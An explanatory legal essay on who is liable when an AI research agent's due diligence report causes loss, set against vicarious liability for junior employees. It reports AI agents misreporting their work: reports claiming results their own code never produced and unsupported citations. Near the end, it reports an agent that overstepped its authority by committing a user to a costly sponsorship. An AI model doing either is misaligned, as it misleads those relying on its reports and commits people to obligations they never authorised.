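# Who is liable when an AI research or analysis agent gets it wrong

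## The junior analyst and the AI agent: the problem and the legal terms

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own searches, tools and intermediate goals. Consultancies, banks and law firms have begun to give AI agents work that junior analysts and associates used to do, such as finding sources, doing calculations and drafting reports. When such a report is wrong, a client can lose a lot of money, and a court may have to decide who pays. Courts have long dealt with juniors' mistakes, but they have almost no case law on mistakes made by AI agents. A writer in Solicitors Journal who reviewed decisions from England and Singapore found none directly on point.

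Suppose a client is considering buying a company and pays a consultancy £40,000 for due diligence, the investigation a buyer makes before a purchase. The client plans to pay eight times the company's annual profit. About £250,000 of that profit comes from a single supply contract, which ends next year and which the customer will not renew. The consultancy's report misses this, so the client treats the £250,000 as lasting income and overpays by eight times that amount, about £2 million.

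In version A, a junior analyst made the error. In version B, an AI agent read the files and wrote the draft, which a manager skimmed for ten minutes before sending it out. Both versions produced the same report, word for word, and the same loss.

### How an AI agent writes a report, and where errors enter

The consultancy gives the AI agent a task in ordinary language and access to the data room, the collection of files that a seller opens to possible buyers. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) has 21 test tasks of this sort, built from private equity and investment banking work. The requests averaged 240 words and the data rooms 19 files, a mix of contracts, spreadsheets, emails and chat exports that did not always agree with one another.

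The AI agent makes a plan from the request and works through it in a loop. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to three moves: run a search, open a document, or stop. A search returns titles and short snippets, while opening a document returns its full text. The AI agent adds each result to a record of its work and chooses its next move from that record. Once it stops, it writes the report from what it has gathered. Commercial products do more. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a model that can also backtrack, run calculations in the programming language Python and cite particular sentences in its sources.

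The AI agent can misread a document at any turn of that loop. It may rely on a snippet and never open the supply contract, open it but not use the clause that matters, or stop before it reaches the file. Yu and colleagues list these as separate types of error. A document can also mislead the agent, such as a one-page summary in the seller's files that wrongly says every major contract has five years to run. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports an experiment on 100 tasks roughly like this. One task was to find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and had also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The certificates and delivery records together identified one company. The researchers then added a short trade article that named a different one. Across all 100 tasks, four models that had done well without the misleading documents lost 66 to 88 percentage points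 of accuracy when these were added, often after retrieving the truthful records.

Wrong inputs are a bigger worry than wrong arithmetic. In a lending task, Hahn and colleagues saw AI agents correctly calculate how much debt a company could carry, but from the wrong earnings subtotal. In another task, the agents correctly applied a drug royalty's payment rules to a forecast that left out an entire sales channel. The consultancy's error is also in the inputs, since the multiplication by eight is correct.

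An AI agent can find adverse or useful evidence and still leave it out. In one of the *DeepFinance* acquisitions, the closing date was decisive because moving it lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. Leading models identified the buyer's right to choose the date in several attempts but didn't use it in any of them.

The agent can also introduce errors when it writes the draft. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) classified the failures in about 1,000 reports and found that over 39% of the failures occurred in the writing, notably content that looked professional but had no support. The most obvious error is citing a source that does not exist. It is harder to notice when a real source does not support the sentence citing it, which *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) treats as a typical fault of research AI agents, alongside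 one-sided and overconfident answers. The consultancy's report might overstate a finding by saying "the customer base is secure" when the files show only that no customer has given notice yet.

Some of these errors are much harder than others for the manager in version B to spot. Looking up a reference will expose an invented source, but it won't reveal a source that was left out. The programmer Willison (2025) singled out omission as the error of such tools that users cannot easily spot. The supply contract is an omission, so the report contains no sentence about it for the manager to doubt. Some other errors cannot be detected by a reviewer who reads only the finished report. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 scientific research runs together with their code and logs. They point to reports that claim a result the AI agent's own code does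 not produce, or describe a method that the logs show it never ran.

A deployer can put the check earlier. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed with a German law firm, that sorts files by type and then extracts answers to set questions, each with a quoted passage and page number. No answer can enter the report until a lawyer has confirmed or corrected it. The paper's sample report has a row for material contracts, rated high risk, with a note to confirm the termination provisions. Following that note would have saved the client £2 million. But a file's type determines which questions the system applies to it. If the system put the supply contract under the wrong type and a hurried lawyer confirmed the label, the question about its end date might never come up.

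### The people and firms involved

The consultancy is the deployer, the firm that puts an AI agent to work and uses or sells its output. The manager is the reviewer, who is responsible for checking the work before anyone relies on it. The client paid for the report. A bank that reads the report and helps finance the purchase is an outsider, because it relied on the work without buying it.

The developer is the company that builds the model or the AI agent and supplies it to the deployer. Several companies may share this role. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a Singapore government body that convened over 20 lawyers, separately lists makers of models, tools, platforms and finished systems. Each controls something different, which makes it harder to trace an error to its origin.

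In the older, legal meaning of the word, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, with power to affect the principal's legal position. A broker who signs a purchase for an investor is an example. An AI agent is not a legal agent because it is not a person. IMDA's group briefly considered whether the rules on legal agents could help, then gave priority to contract and tort.

### Contract, negligence and the kind of loss

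A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. The consultancy promised the client a report for £40,000, and in English law such a promise ordinarily carries a duty to use reasonable skill and care. If the consultancy failed to meet that duty, the client can claim for breach of contract. The bank normally cannot, because only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Lawyers call this rule privity.

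Tort is the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Its duties do not depend on anyone having agreed to them. The tort that matters most here is negligence, and a claimant has to prove four things:

- Duty: the consultancy owed the claimant a duty to take care. Towards a paying client this is easy to show; towards the bank it is open to argument.
- Breach: the consultancy's conduct fell below the standard of care, the level of care against which a court measures it. A missed clause does not prove this by itself, since careful people miss things too.
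- Causation: the breach caused the loss. If the client already knew about the contract from its own lawyers, or would have paid the same price regardless, the claim fails.
- Loss: the client suffered damage that it can prove and that the law does not regard as too remote. Here that is the £2 million.

According to IMDA's paper, the type of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but the manner in which it came about does not. This weakens a deployer's objection that nobody could have predicted the AI agent's particular mistake. Members of the group did worry about AI agents causing wholly unforeseen types of harm, but a buyer overpaying because of a bad due diligence report is not an example of that.

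Strict liability applies however careful the work was, so the consultancy would owe the £2 million even if five experts had checked every page. Professional work seldom carries strict liability, but a contract can create it. In *Platform Funding v Bank of Scotland* (2008), a surveyor had valued the wrong house. The majority in the Court of Appeal held that the surveyor's side had promised outright to value the right one, so careful work was no defence. Law-Now's *Surveyors duties when exercising reasonable skill and care is not enough* finds the dissent more persuasive. Sir Anthony Clarke, dissenting, thought it "a very odd agreement" for a surveyor to make at so low a fee. The wording of the consultancy's promise matters too. It would take on more risk by signing "We will list every major contract and its end date" than "we will review the major contracts with reasonable care".

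The client's loss is also pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. If the consultancy's driver had backed a van into the client's warehouse, the repair bill would be ordinary property damage. Courts in England and the United States restrict negligence claims for pure economic loss because a wrong figure in a report can reach any number of people. Broadly, a claimant needs a special reason for recovery, usually that the adviser took on responsibility towards that claimant, who then relied on the advice. The client fits this description, but the bank would have to argue that it does too.

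### Three routes from the error to the firm

In version A the client has three ways to make the consultancy pay, and can plead them together, though it recovers its loss only once. The first is vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer was not at fault. It depends on the relationship between the two and the link between the job and the wrong. The second is the duty to supervise, under which the firm is liable for its own carelessness in choosing, instructing and checking the people who do the work. The third is a claim that the consultancy itself failed the client, whoever erred inside the firm, by breaking the contract or by professional negligence, meaning work below the skill and care of a reasonably competent member of the profession.

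| Route | What the client points to in version A | What the client points to in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The junior's careless reading | At most, the manager's ten-minute skim |
| Duty to supervise | How the firm trained the junior and checked the draft | How the firm chose the AI agent, instructed it and checked the draft |
| Failing the client | The missing contract | The missing contract |

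The client might also sue the junior. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the Court of Appeal held an employed valuer liable to a house buyer for a careless mortgage valuation, although the two had never met and the fee had gone to the employer. Estates Gazette's *Attention to duty* calls the result harsh, because the firm's owner was bankrupt and its insurance policy had been cancelled, which left the valuer exposed. A commercial client may find it harder to win such a claim. isurv's case note *Bradford and Bingley plc v Hayes* describes a later claim by a mortgage lender against a director who had valued a flat negligently. The firm was liable, but the director was not, because there was no clear evidence that the director had accepted personal responsibility. The judge relied mainly on the company's separate legal identity, but seems also to have given weight to the lender's being a business.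 It is therefore uncertain how far an employed junior is personally liable to a commercial client. This affects the firm too, because it is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong.

### What changes when nobody made the mistake

In version B an AI agent made the error, and the client cannot sue it because it is not a legal person and has no money. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, raises the possibility of giving AI separate legal personality. According to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025), the commission described the idea as potentially radical and proposed no specific reform.

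*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, addresses the present position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued it in July 2026. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it concludes nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, but an employer can be liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using one. This shifts attention to how the manager read the report, rather than how the AI agent read the contract.

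Being unable to sue an AI agent loses the client little money. Wright Hassall's *Courts dismiss two Merrett v Babb type professional negligence claims* points out that claimants normally pursue the employer, which carries the insurance. The more serious loss is the employer's ability to discipline whoever does the work. A junior analyst knows while reading the file that missing an important clause may mean losing a bonus or a job. The consultancy can change an AI agent's instructions or cancel the subscription, but the prospect of cancellation does not make software read more carefully. Any pressure to take care has to be put on the people who build, choose and check the agent.

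The volume of reports is also a problem. The *DeepFinance* tasks take a professional 27.1 hours on average, so an analyst working 1,700 hours a year would finish about 63. The models attempted them for between $0.12 and about $12 each, though even the best met only 57.6% of the graders' criteria. At the highest price, a thousand reports would cost about $12,000. A manager would need 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, to skim each one for ten minutes, and far longer to read them properly. The errors may also be less scattered than those of a human team, whose members have different bad habits. If an AI agent tends to trust a seller's summary over the underlying contracts, the same weakness is present in every report it writes from such a summary, whichever client the report is for.

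## When an employer answers for an employee's mistake

In version A, a junior analyst missed the supply contract, and the client's first way to claim against the consultancy is through vicarious liability. The client has to show that somebody committed a tort, that this person was the consultancy's employee or in a similar position, and that the tort was closely connected with the work. Lord Pearce, an English judge, said in 1965 that the doctrine had grown from "social convenience and rough justice". The modern tests are more orderly than that suggests, but *The Supreme Court Examine Vicarious Liability for Rape* (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2023) describes the remark as still apt.

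Many of the leading cases concern sexual abuse and assault, because courts hearing those claims had to decide how far an employer's liability extends. The same tests apply when an employee carelessly prepares a due diligence report.

### Somebody must have committed a tort

Burrows (2023) gives the current English statement of the law in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB*, and the other four Supreme Court judges agreed. An employer is vicariously liable because its employee committed a tort against the claimant, breaching a duty that the employee owed. The employer need not have owed the claimant any duty.

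For the employer this resembles strict liability, because having been careful is no defence. But in a negligence case the employer is liable only if an employee was careless. The law firm Wiggin explains in its summary of a 2020 case that the employee's liability depends on a lack of reasonable care, but the claimant doesn't have to prove that the employer was at fault.

The client therefore has to prove duty, breach, causation and loss against the junior. Duty could be hard to prove because the loss is purely economic. If a court thinks the junior is more like the director in the *Hayes* case, who was not personally liable, than the valuer in *Merrett v Babb*, the vicarious claim fails for lack of a duty, however bad the work was.

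### Employees and contractors

Junior employees and partners both meet the second test easily. Partners matter here because many professional firms are partnerships. Burrows cites a 2002 decision in which the House of Lords held a partnership vicariously liable after one partner dishonestly helped with a breach of fiduciary duty.

A firm's liability is less clear for people who work for it but are not its employees. The main authority is the judgment of Hale (2020) in *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants*. The bank had sent job applicants, many of them teenagers, to a doctor for medical examinations, and some 126 people alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The bank booked the appointments and supplied the form, but the doctor charged a fee for each report, could turn down work and had many other clients. Hale held that the bank was not vicariously liable, because the doctor was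 running an independent business. She compared him to the company that cleans the bank's windows and the auditors who check its books.

A relationship can be akin to employment without an employment contract. Hale discusses a 2016 case in which the prison service was vicariously liable after a prisoner working in the kitchen negligently injured the catering manager. Burrows lists features that courts may compare with ordinary employment, including payment, control, how integral the work is to the organisation, who benefits from it, how appointments begin and end, and whether the role fits into a hierarchy. An unpaid intern at the consultancy would probably resemble an employee in most of these ways.

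The exception for independent contractors can leave an injured person uncompensated. In 2018 two door supervisors outside a Wetherspoon pub restrained a customer so violently that they dislocated his hip. Their employer, a security company, later dissolved with no valid insurance, so the customer sued the pub chain, and a trial judge awarded him £69,775.50. The High Court reversed that decision, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reversal in *Burger v Risk Solutions BG Ltd* (Newey, 2026). The security company was a true independent contractor, and a firm that hires one is not usually vicariously liable for the contractor's employees. It made no difference that the pub needed security or that the guards were part of an established team there. Lord Justice Bean, who agreed "with regret", said that the customer "gets nothing". The UK Supreme Court refused permission to appeal in September 2026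 because the case raised no arguable point of law (*Burger v Risk Solutions BG Limited and another*, 2026).

This affects consultancies that borrow analysts from agencies. Newey allowed for cases in which the hirer has really taken over control, as in *Hawley v Luminar Leisure* (2006). In that case, a nightclub's manager gave an agency's doormen detailed orders, including where to stand and when to move, and the club was liable for an assault by one of them. On that reasoning, an agency analyst who works alongside the consultancy's team for a year and takes daily instructions from its manager might count as the consultancy's own. An analyst who prepares tables at the agency's office, using the agency's methods, probably would not.

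The court in *Hawley* asked who was entitled, and therefore obliged, to control the doorman's act so as to prevent it. Control matters because a firm that decides how people do the work can change a method that produces mistakes. A customer who orders only a result usually can't, but the contractor sets the price and keeps the profit, so it can build the cost of mistakes into the fee. Another concern is how far liability would extend. Newey quotes an 1840 judgment in which Baron Parke warned that a shopper might become liable for the carelessness of a shopman bringing the goods home.

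Control over how work is done is a poor test of whether a skilled worker is an employee, since few hospital managers could tell a surgeon how to operate. Hale accepts that an employer today can usually tell an employee what to do but not always how to do it. Control therefore seldom decides an English case by itself, although a complete lack of control points against liability.

### Work, vendettas and frolics

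The third test is whether the wrong was so closely connected with the employee's authorised work that a court can fairly treat it as part of the job. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020), a member of a supermarket's internal audit team had the task of sending payroll data to the outside auditors, but he also posted it online because of a grudge over disciplinary proceedings. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, even though his job gave him the data, because he was trying to harm his employer. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases* contrasts an employee who is furthering the employer's business, "however misguidedly", with one who is "on a frolic of his own".

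An employer is not liable merely because the wrong would not have happened without the job. In *BXB*, an elder of a Jehovah's Witness congregation raped a member of the congregation at his home. Burrows accepted that the elder's role was akin to employment and that she would not have been in the room without it. The claim still failed, because he was not doing an elder's work at the time and she was there mainly as a close friend. 39 Essex Chambers' *Vicarious Liability Continues to Attract Judicial Commentary at the Highest Level* (2026) describes a case that went the other way, in which an immigration officer in the Bahamas took a detained woman to his home and raped her. The trial judge called this a frolic, meaning something outside his job. The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from the Bahamas, found a clear connection to the job, because the officer had custody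 of her only through it and was still purporting to exercise its powers.

An employer usually answers for careless work because the employee is still doing the job, as when a junior misreads a contract during a review. A junior who leaked the client's files out of spite would not be doing the job.

### The American rule

American courts call the doctrine respondeat superior, Latin for "let the superior answer". Many draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential but nonbinding summary of case law. Under section 2.04, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit while acting within the scope of their employment. Section 7.07, which Horton (2024) sets out in full in *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC*, defines that scope. Employees are within it when they perform assigned work or act subject to the employer's control, but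 not when they follow an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

Lawyers often describe this boundary as the difference between a frolic and a detour. A delivery driver who goes two streets out of the way for a sandwich is on a detour, and the employer will probably still be liable for a crash. Taking the van to the beach for the afternoon is a frolic. The employee's purpose can matter a lot. In Horton's case, an employee at a McDonald's in Maine shouted a racial slur at two customers after serving them. The trial judge found that he had not acted to serve the employer, and Maine's highest court upheld judgment for the restaurant's owner.

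Employees who work carelessly or disregard instructions still act within the scope of employment, according to an official comment that Horton quotes. If the consultancy had told the junior to open every contract and the junior read only the seller's summary, the disobedience would not protect the firm. The firm would not be protected by the fact that the junior was working at home at midnight, either. The earlier Restatement's test was whether conduct fell substantially within authorised hours and places, which suited professional staff badly, and the 2006 version dropped that wording.

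The American definition of an employee emphasizes how the work is done more than the English cases do. Under section 7.07, the employer must control, or have the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work. *Viado v. Domino's Pizza, LLC* explains that such an employer directs how the employee does the work as well as the end result. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* contrasts a store clerk, who works as the owner instructs, with an electrician, who fixes the lights as he sees fit. The junior analyst is like the clerk, since the manager can prescribe the template, the order of the files and the questions to ask of each contract.

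### Recovering the money from the junior

Vicarious liability makes the employer liable as well as the employee, so if the junior committed a tort, the client can sue the junior, the consultancy or both. An employer that has paid the client can, in theory, then claim the money from the employee.

In the classic English example, *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The father recovered damages from the company. Its insurer paid them, then sued the son in the company's name. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that the driver had broken an implied term of his employment contract to take reasonable care, and so had to reimburse the company.

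The decision was unpopular. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct, and professional liability policies often bar insurers from pursuing employees who were not dishonest. Such a claim would seldom be worth much anyway, since a junior earning £35,000 a year would need 57 years of pre-tax pay to cover £2 million. A consultancy that sued its analysts would also find it harder to hire new ones, and the junior would probably show in their defence how little time the firm had allowed for the work. In practice the employer or its insurer bears the loss, though the junior risks losing their job and reputation.

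### Why the employer pays

English judges now justify vicarious liability mainly by risk and profit. As Burrows describes the core idea, an employer who benefits from people's work should bear the cost of the wrongs they commit in doing it. The employer also creates the risk by assigning the work. This argument explains the contractor exception well, because contractors take the profits of their own businesses, but it explains less well why liability requires a tort. The consultancy profits from all its reports, and selling them creates a risk of both careless and unavoidable errors, but vicarious liability covers only the careless ones. Taken to its conclusion, the argument would support strict liability for the whole business. It also doesn't depend on the wrongdoer being a person, since a builder profits from a crane and creates risks by using it.

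Another argument is that the employer can prevent errors. It can hire better people, allow more time, improve the checklist or dismiss someone who keeps missing things. Hale notes that Canada's Supreme Court relied partly on deterrence in a 1999 case about abuse in a children's home. English courts have been less receptive, and Burrows cites an earlier observation that their case law had not given deterrence as a reason for the doctrine. The duty to supervise also encourages prevention, but a client can rarely see inside a firm well enough to prove that it gave too little training or set too tight a deadline. With vicarious liability, proof of the junior's carelessness is enough, so the firm has a reason to fix faults that an outsider would never find. The threat of dismissal works only on a person who minds being dismissed, but a firm can add a second check or refuse a rushed job whether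 or not a human made the mistake.

Claimants sue employers because employers can pay, but ability to pay is a weak justification for liability by itself. Hale reports the view that it is not in itself a principled reason for liability, though a court may sometimes consider the lack of any other source of compensation. Wetherspoon could easily have paid the injured customer, but the claim still failed. The argument does not, however, require a human wrongdoer.

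The loss-spreading argument is a little stronger. If the consultancy sells 1,000 reports a year at £40,000 each and one of them causes a £2 million loss, it can cover the loss by adding £2,000, or 5%, to every fee. Insurance spreads losses in much the same way across many firms. This argument, too, applies whether a person or an AI agent made the error. But clients can also spread losses, and a large investment fund may absorb £2 million more easily than a consultancy with ten staff. Crossland Solicitors suggests that big employers' ability to insure influenced the lower courts in *Morrison*, whose decisions the Supreme Court reversed.

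So only part of the prevention argument needs the wrongdoer to be a person, but the tests need someone who owed a duty, broke it and worked in a relationship like employment. Anyone who wants to extend the doctrine to AI agents will find the reasons for the doctrine more helpful than the tests, but English courts start with the tests. Burrows allows judges to use the underlying policy as a final check in difficult cases, but not in place of the tests.

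### The junior's error, test by test

Suppose the supply contract was in a folder called "Material contracts", with its end date on the first page. The junior was short of time and copied the seller's summary without opening the file. That looks careless, and it was a tort if the junior owed the client a personal duty. In that case, the consultancy is vicariously liable for the £2 million, because the junior is its employee and reviewing contracts was the assigned work. It is liable even if the manager trained the junior well and reviewed the draft carefully.

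Now suppose the seller had saved the contract under the name of an old office lease, as a scanned image that a text search could not read. The junior searched for every customer's name, opened every file that looked relevant and asked the seller for a full list of contracts, but the seller's list left this one out. A careful junior could have made the same mistake, whatever level of skill the law expects of a beginner. The client has still overpaid by £2 million, and the consultancy has its fee and its insurance. But the junior committed no tort, so the consultancy cannot be vicariously liable.

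The manager is an employee too, so the client could try to show that the manager was careless. If the manager also took reasonable care, the vicarious claim fails. The client would then have to show that the consultancy broke an obligation of its own, such as a promise in the contract to list every major customer agreement and its end date.

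## Whether vicarious liability can be extended to AI agents

In version B no junior read the files, so the client's vicarious claim lacks its first element, a tort for which the consultancy could be liable. An AI agent is not a legal person and owes the client no duty of care, so it commits no tort, however bad its report is.

An AI agent cannot commit a tort, so a court does not reach the question of employment. In *Barclays*, the doctor could certainly commit torts, but the claimants' problem was that he did not work for the bank in the way an employee does. The obstacle also differs from a defendant's inability to pay. If the junior in version A had died or gone bankrupt before the trial, the consultancy would still be liable because the tort would still have happened.

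American law has the same gap. The *Restatement of Agency (Third)* defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act for them, and the other consents. An official comment adds that a computer program cannot be a principal or a legal agent, because programs are instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty tool. The comment dates from long before software could plan a due diligence review, but a judge who departed from it would have to explain how software can consent.

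### The UK statement of July 2026

Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, set out the English position in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce, which is supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, published the statement on 7 July 2026.

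No court has to follow the statement. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes the statement's warning that it "is not intended to be legal advice". It may still carry weight, since English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out. The taskforce tries to predict how judges will apply existing law to new technology. Its role does not include proposing reforms, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, so the statement is better evidence of current law than of how the law should change.

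The statement defines AI as "technology that is autonomous" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, 2026). Whittaker explains that the drafters meant technology with an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the result. An AI agent that picks its own searches easily fits this definition. These features also make the agent more like a junior employee than a spreadsheet, but in the drafters' view they do not make it a person, so the statement rules out vicarious liability for the AI itself.

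An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI. Suppose the consultancy's manager gives the AI agent a data room full of scanned documents, knowing that it cannot read them. The manager is then the one who was careless, and the AI agent is only the tool. The drafters see no difference between this and any other case of careless staff.

The final version of the statement also covers non-delegable duties, which the consultation draft had left out. The holder of a non-delegable duty remains liable for its performance even after carefully entrusting the work to someone else. An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is an example. According to Mishcon de Reya's summary of the statement, the holder of such a duty is likely to be liable if AI causes a harm that the holder had to protect against, even if the holder was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

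The drafters' example is an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken on.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) emphasise in *New tech old law part 2* that non-delegable duties are rare. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority's duty to her was non-delegable. The court had in mind people such as children and patients, who are in the defendant's care and depend on it for protection. A corporate client with its own lawyers is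 in a very different position. It would do better to rely on its contract, since a firm that has promised careful work does not normally escape that promise by giving the work to somebody else.

There is also some doubt about how far a non-delegable duty reaches when nobody was careless. In Bishop and Richards-Gaskin's summary of *Woodland*, the duty-holder is liable because the party it gave the work to was negligent. The NHS example fits this if the developer was at fault for the defect. If the trust chose the tool carefully and the developer built it carefully, a patient would need a court to treat the tool's own error as if it were negligence. Vicarious liability would require much the same step.

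Where no such duty or contract applies and nobody was at fault, the drafters say that the person who suffered the loss generally bears it. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes their wording, that "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

### Strict liability on the model of a penniless worker

Several scholars think the law should go further. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposes strict liability for harm caused by AI, modelled on respondeat superior. Lawyers call a worker who has no money to pay damages judgment-proof. Suing such a worker is pointless, so the victim sues the principal, who can buy insurance, train the worker better or give the worker less to do. Lior argues that AI systems are always judgment-proof, and would therefore hold the human or corporate principal liable without requiring proof that the principal was at fault.

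It is difficult to identify an AI agent's principal, which might be the system's owner, operator, designer, trainer or programmer. Lior rejects any rule that names one of them in advance and argues that a court should ask who was best able to monitor and guide the system in the particular case. In one of Lior's examples, a security robot runs over an infant at a shopping centre. The centre owns the robot and sets its patrol route, so it is probably the principal. If the robot's designer knew about the fault and did not update the software, the designer is also a principal.

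In another example, closer to the consultancy's case, a company uses a hiring algorithm that discriminates. If the company chose the measures of a good candidate and acted on the results, Lior would treat it as the only principal. If the designer built those measures in, the case for making both liable is stronger. The consultancy chose the task, supplied the files and sold the report, so it looks like a principal. The developer may be another if its training led the AI agent to rely on sellers' summaries. Lior would make several principals jointly and severally liable, so the client could recover the whole £2 million from either.

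Lior also drops the question of whether the wrong fell within the scope of the job, because an AI system, unlike a human employee with a private life, has no purposes other than its principal's. Lior worries instead about "excessive loyalty", the risk that a system takes extreme steps to finish what its principal asked for.

This scheme is workable, but it goes beyond vicarious liability. An employer is vicariously liable only when an employee has committed a tort, and Lior's version has no clear equivalent of that requirement. A consultancy would not be vicariously liable if a careful junior missed the scanned contract with the misleading name, but it apparently would owe £2 million if its AI agent made the same excusable error. There may be good reasons to treat the two cases differently, such as the number of reports an AI agent can produce, but they do not come from the comparison with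 an employee.

### Treating the machine's conduct as a tort

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, tries to keep vicarious liability's requirement of a tort. Huberman thinks liability for every harm a machine causes would be foreign to tort law, and instead proposes a new category, the "pure legal agent". Such a machine's actions can have legal consequences for its deployer but never for itself.

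A court would first compare the machine's outward conduct with that of a reasonable person. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian has acted negligently if and only if a reasonable driver would have noticed the sign and avoided the collision. The court would then ask whether the machine was working for the deployer and whether the harm happened in the course of that work, and neither step would require anyone to examine the code.

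Huberman supports the first step with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, though one could in principle work through its program line by line. Huberman would let judges take a similar shortcut without deciding whether machines really have beliefs or wants. The justification for holding the deployer liable is the same as for employers. Deploying machines, like hiring staff, creates a risk of particular torts even when it is done carefully.

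Huberman acknowledges that this is a legal fiction and lists where it does not fit. A machine cannot agree to work for anyone, a victim cannot sue it, and a deployer that has paid the victim cannot recover the money from it. The last two matter little here because victims and employers rarely bring such claims against junior staff.

A bigger difficulty is that Huberman's theory concerns machines with bodies that injure people or damage property. A driver owes a duty of care to any pedestrian nearby, but a duty to protect someone from pure economic loss usually depends on the defendant having taken on responsibility towards that person. An AI agent cannot take on responsibility, so a court would have to pretend that it had, adding a second fiction to the first. The court could instead ask whether the consultancy took on responsibility, which is easy to show because it signed a contract with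 the client. But the client would then be suing the consultancy for breaching its own duty, and the consultancy's liability would not be vicarious.

Extending vicarious liability to AI agents would help third parties injured by machines more than clients who paid for a bad report. A client would still gain something if its contract limited what the firm itself had promised, though a well-drafted limit would probably cover a vicarious liability claim too.

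### Objective standards and attributed intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, put less weight on the machine's legal status. They would hold AI programs to objective standards of conduct, which don't depend on the actor's intentions, as negligence law already does with people. In practice, these standards would bind the people and companies that design and use the programs. One of their principles is that using an AI agent in place of a human should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

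That sounds right for a client who pays £40,000 in both versions, but it could mean two things. On the narrower reading, the consultancy must take as much care as before, and few people would disagree. On the wider reading, it must also accept as much liability as before, including liability for slips that it could not have prevented by taking care. Only the wider reading fills the gap left by the missing junior. Ayres and Balkin give it some support by comparing the user of an AI program to a principal who is responsible for a legal agent's acts. But they also discuss liability for careless supervision and training, and they let the applicable standard vary from negligence to strict liability.

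Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), answer the worry that extending vicarious liability to AI agents would turn software into a legal person. They separate three questions: whether an AI system has legal status, whether the law should attribute its conduct to somebody, and how society should manage the risk and compensate victims. A court can attribute an AI system's conduct to somebody without giving the system legal status. Contract law already works this way. Statutes in the United States recognise contracts that software concludes without human review, and the business that deployed the software is bound by them.

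They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far it chooses its own means
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

A test of the second factor ran AI agents through 50 trials in which one failure led to another. The agents sometimes gave up on the task but never drifted to a different goal.

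An AI agent that writes due diligence reports would do well on all five. It chooses its own searches, works steadily towards a report, writes in a way that invites trust, is hard to explain and operates in finance. But none of this helps a court decide whether missing the supply contract was careless. Intent matters in a claim for deceit, where the claimant has to prove the defendant's state of mind. Nobody in version B meant to mislead the client, so the client needs a way to attribute carelessness.

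### When an AI agent departs from its task

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that the deployer's position depends on how the harmful step relates to the human's plan. In one example from press reports, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

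For Yao, the sponsorship was an unauthorised way of pursuing an authorised goal. The closest human comparison is an independent contractor, who chooses how to do the work. On that comparison, the user is not automatically liable for the agent's method, although it matters whether the user controlled or knowingly approved it. Responsibility may instead fall on whoever let the agent make large commitments without asking first.

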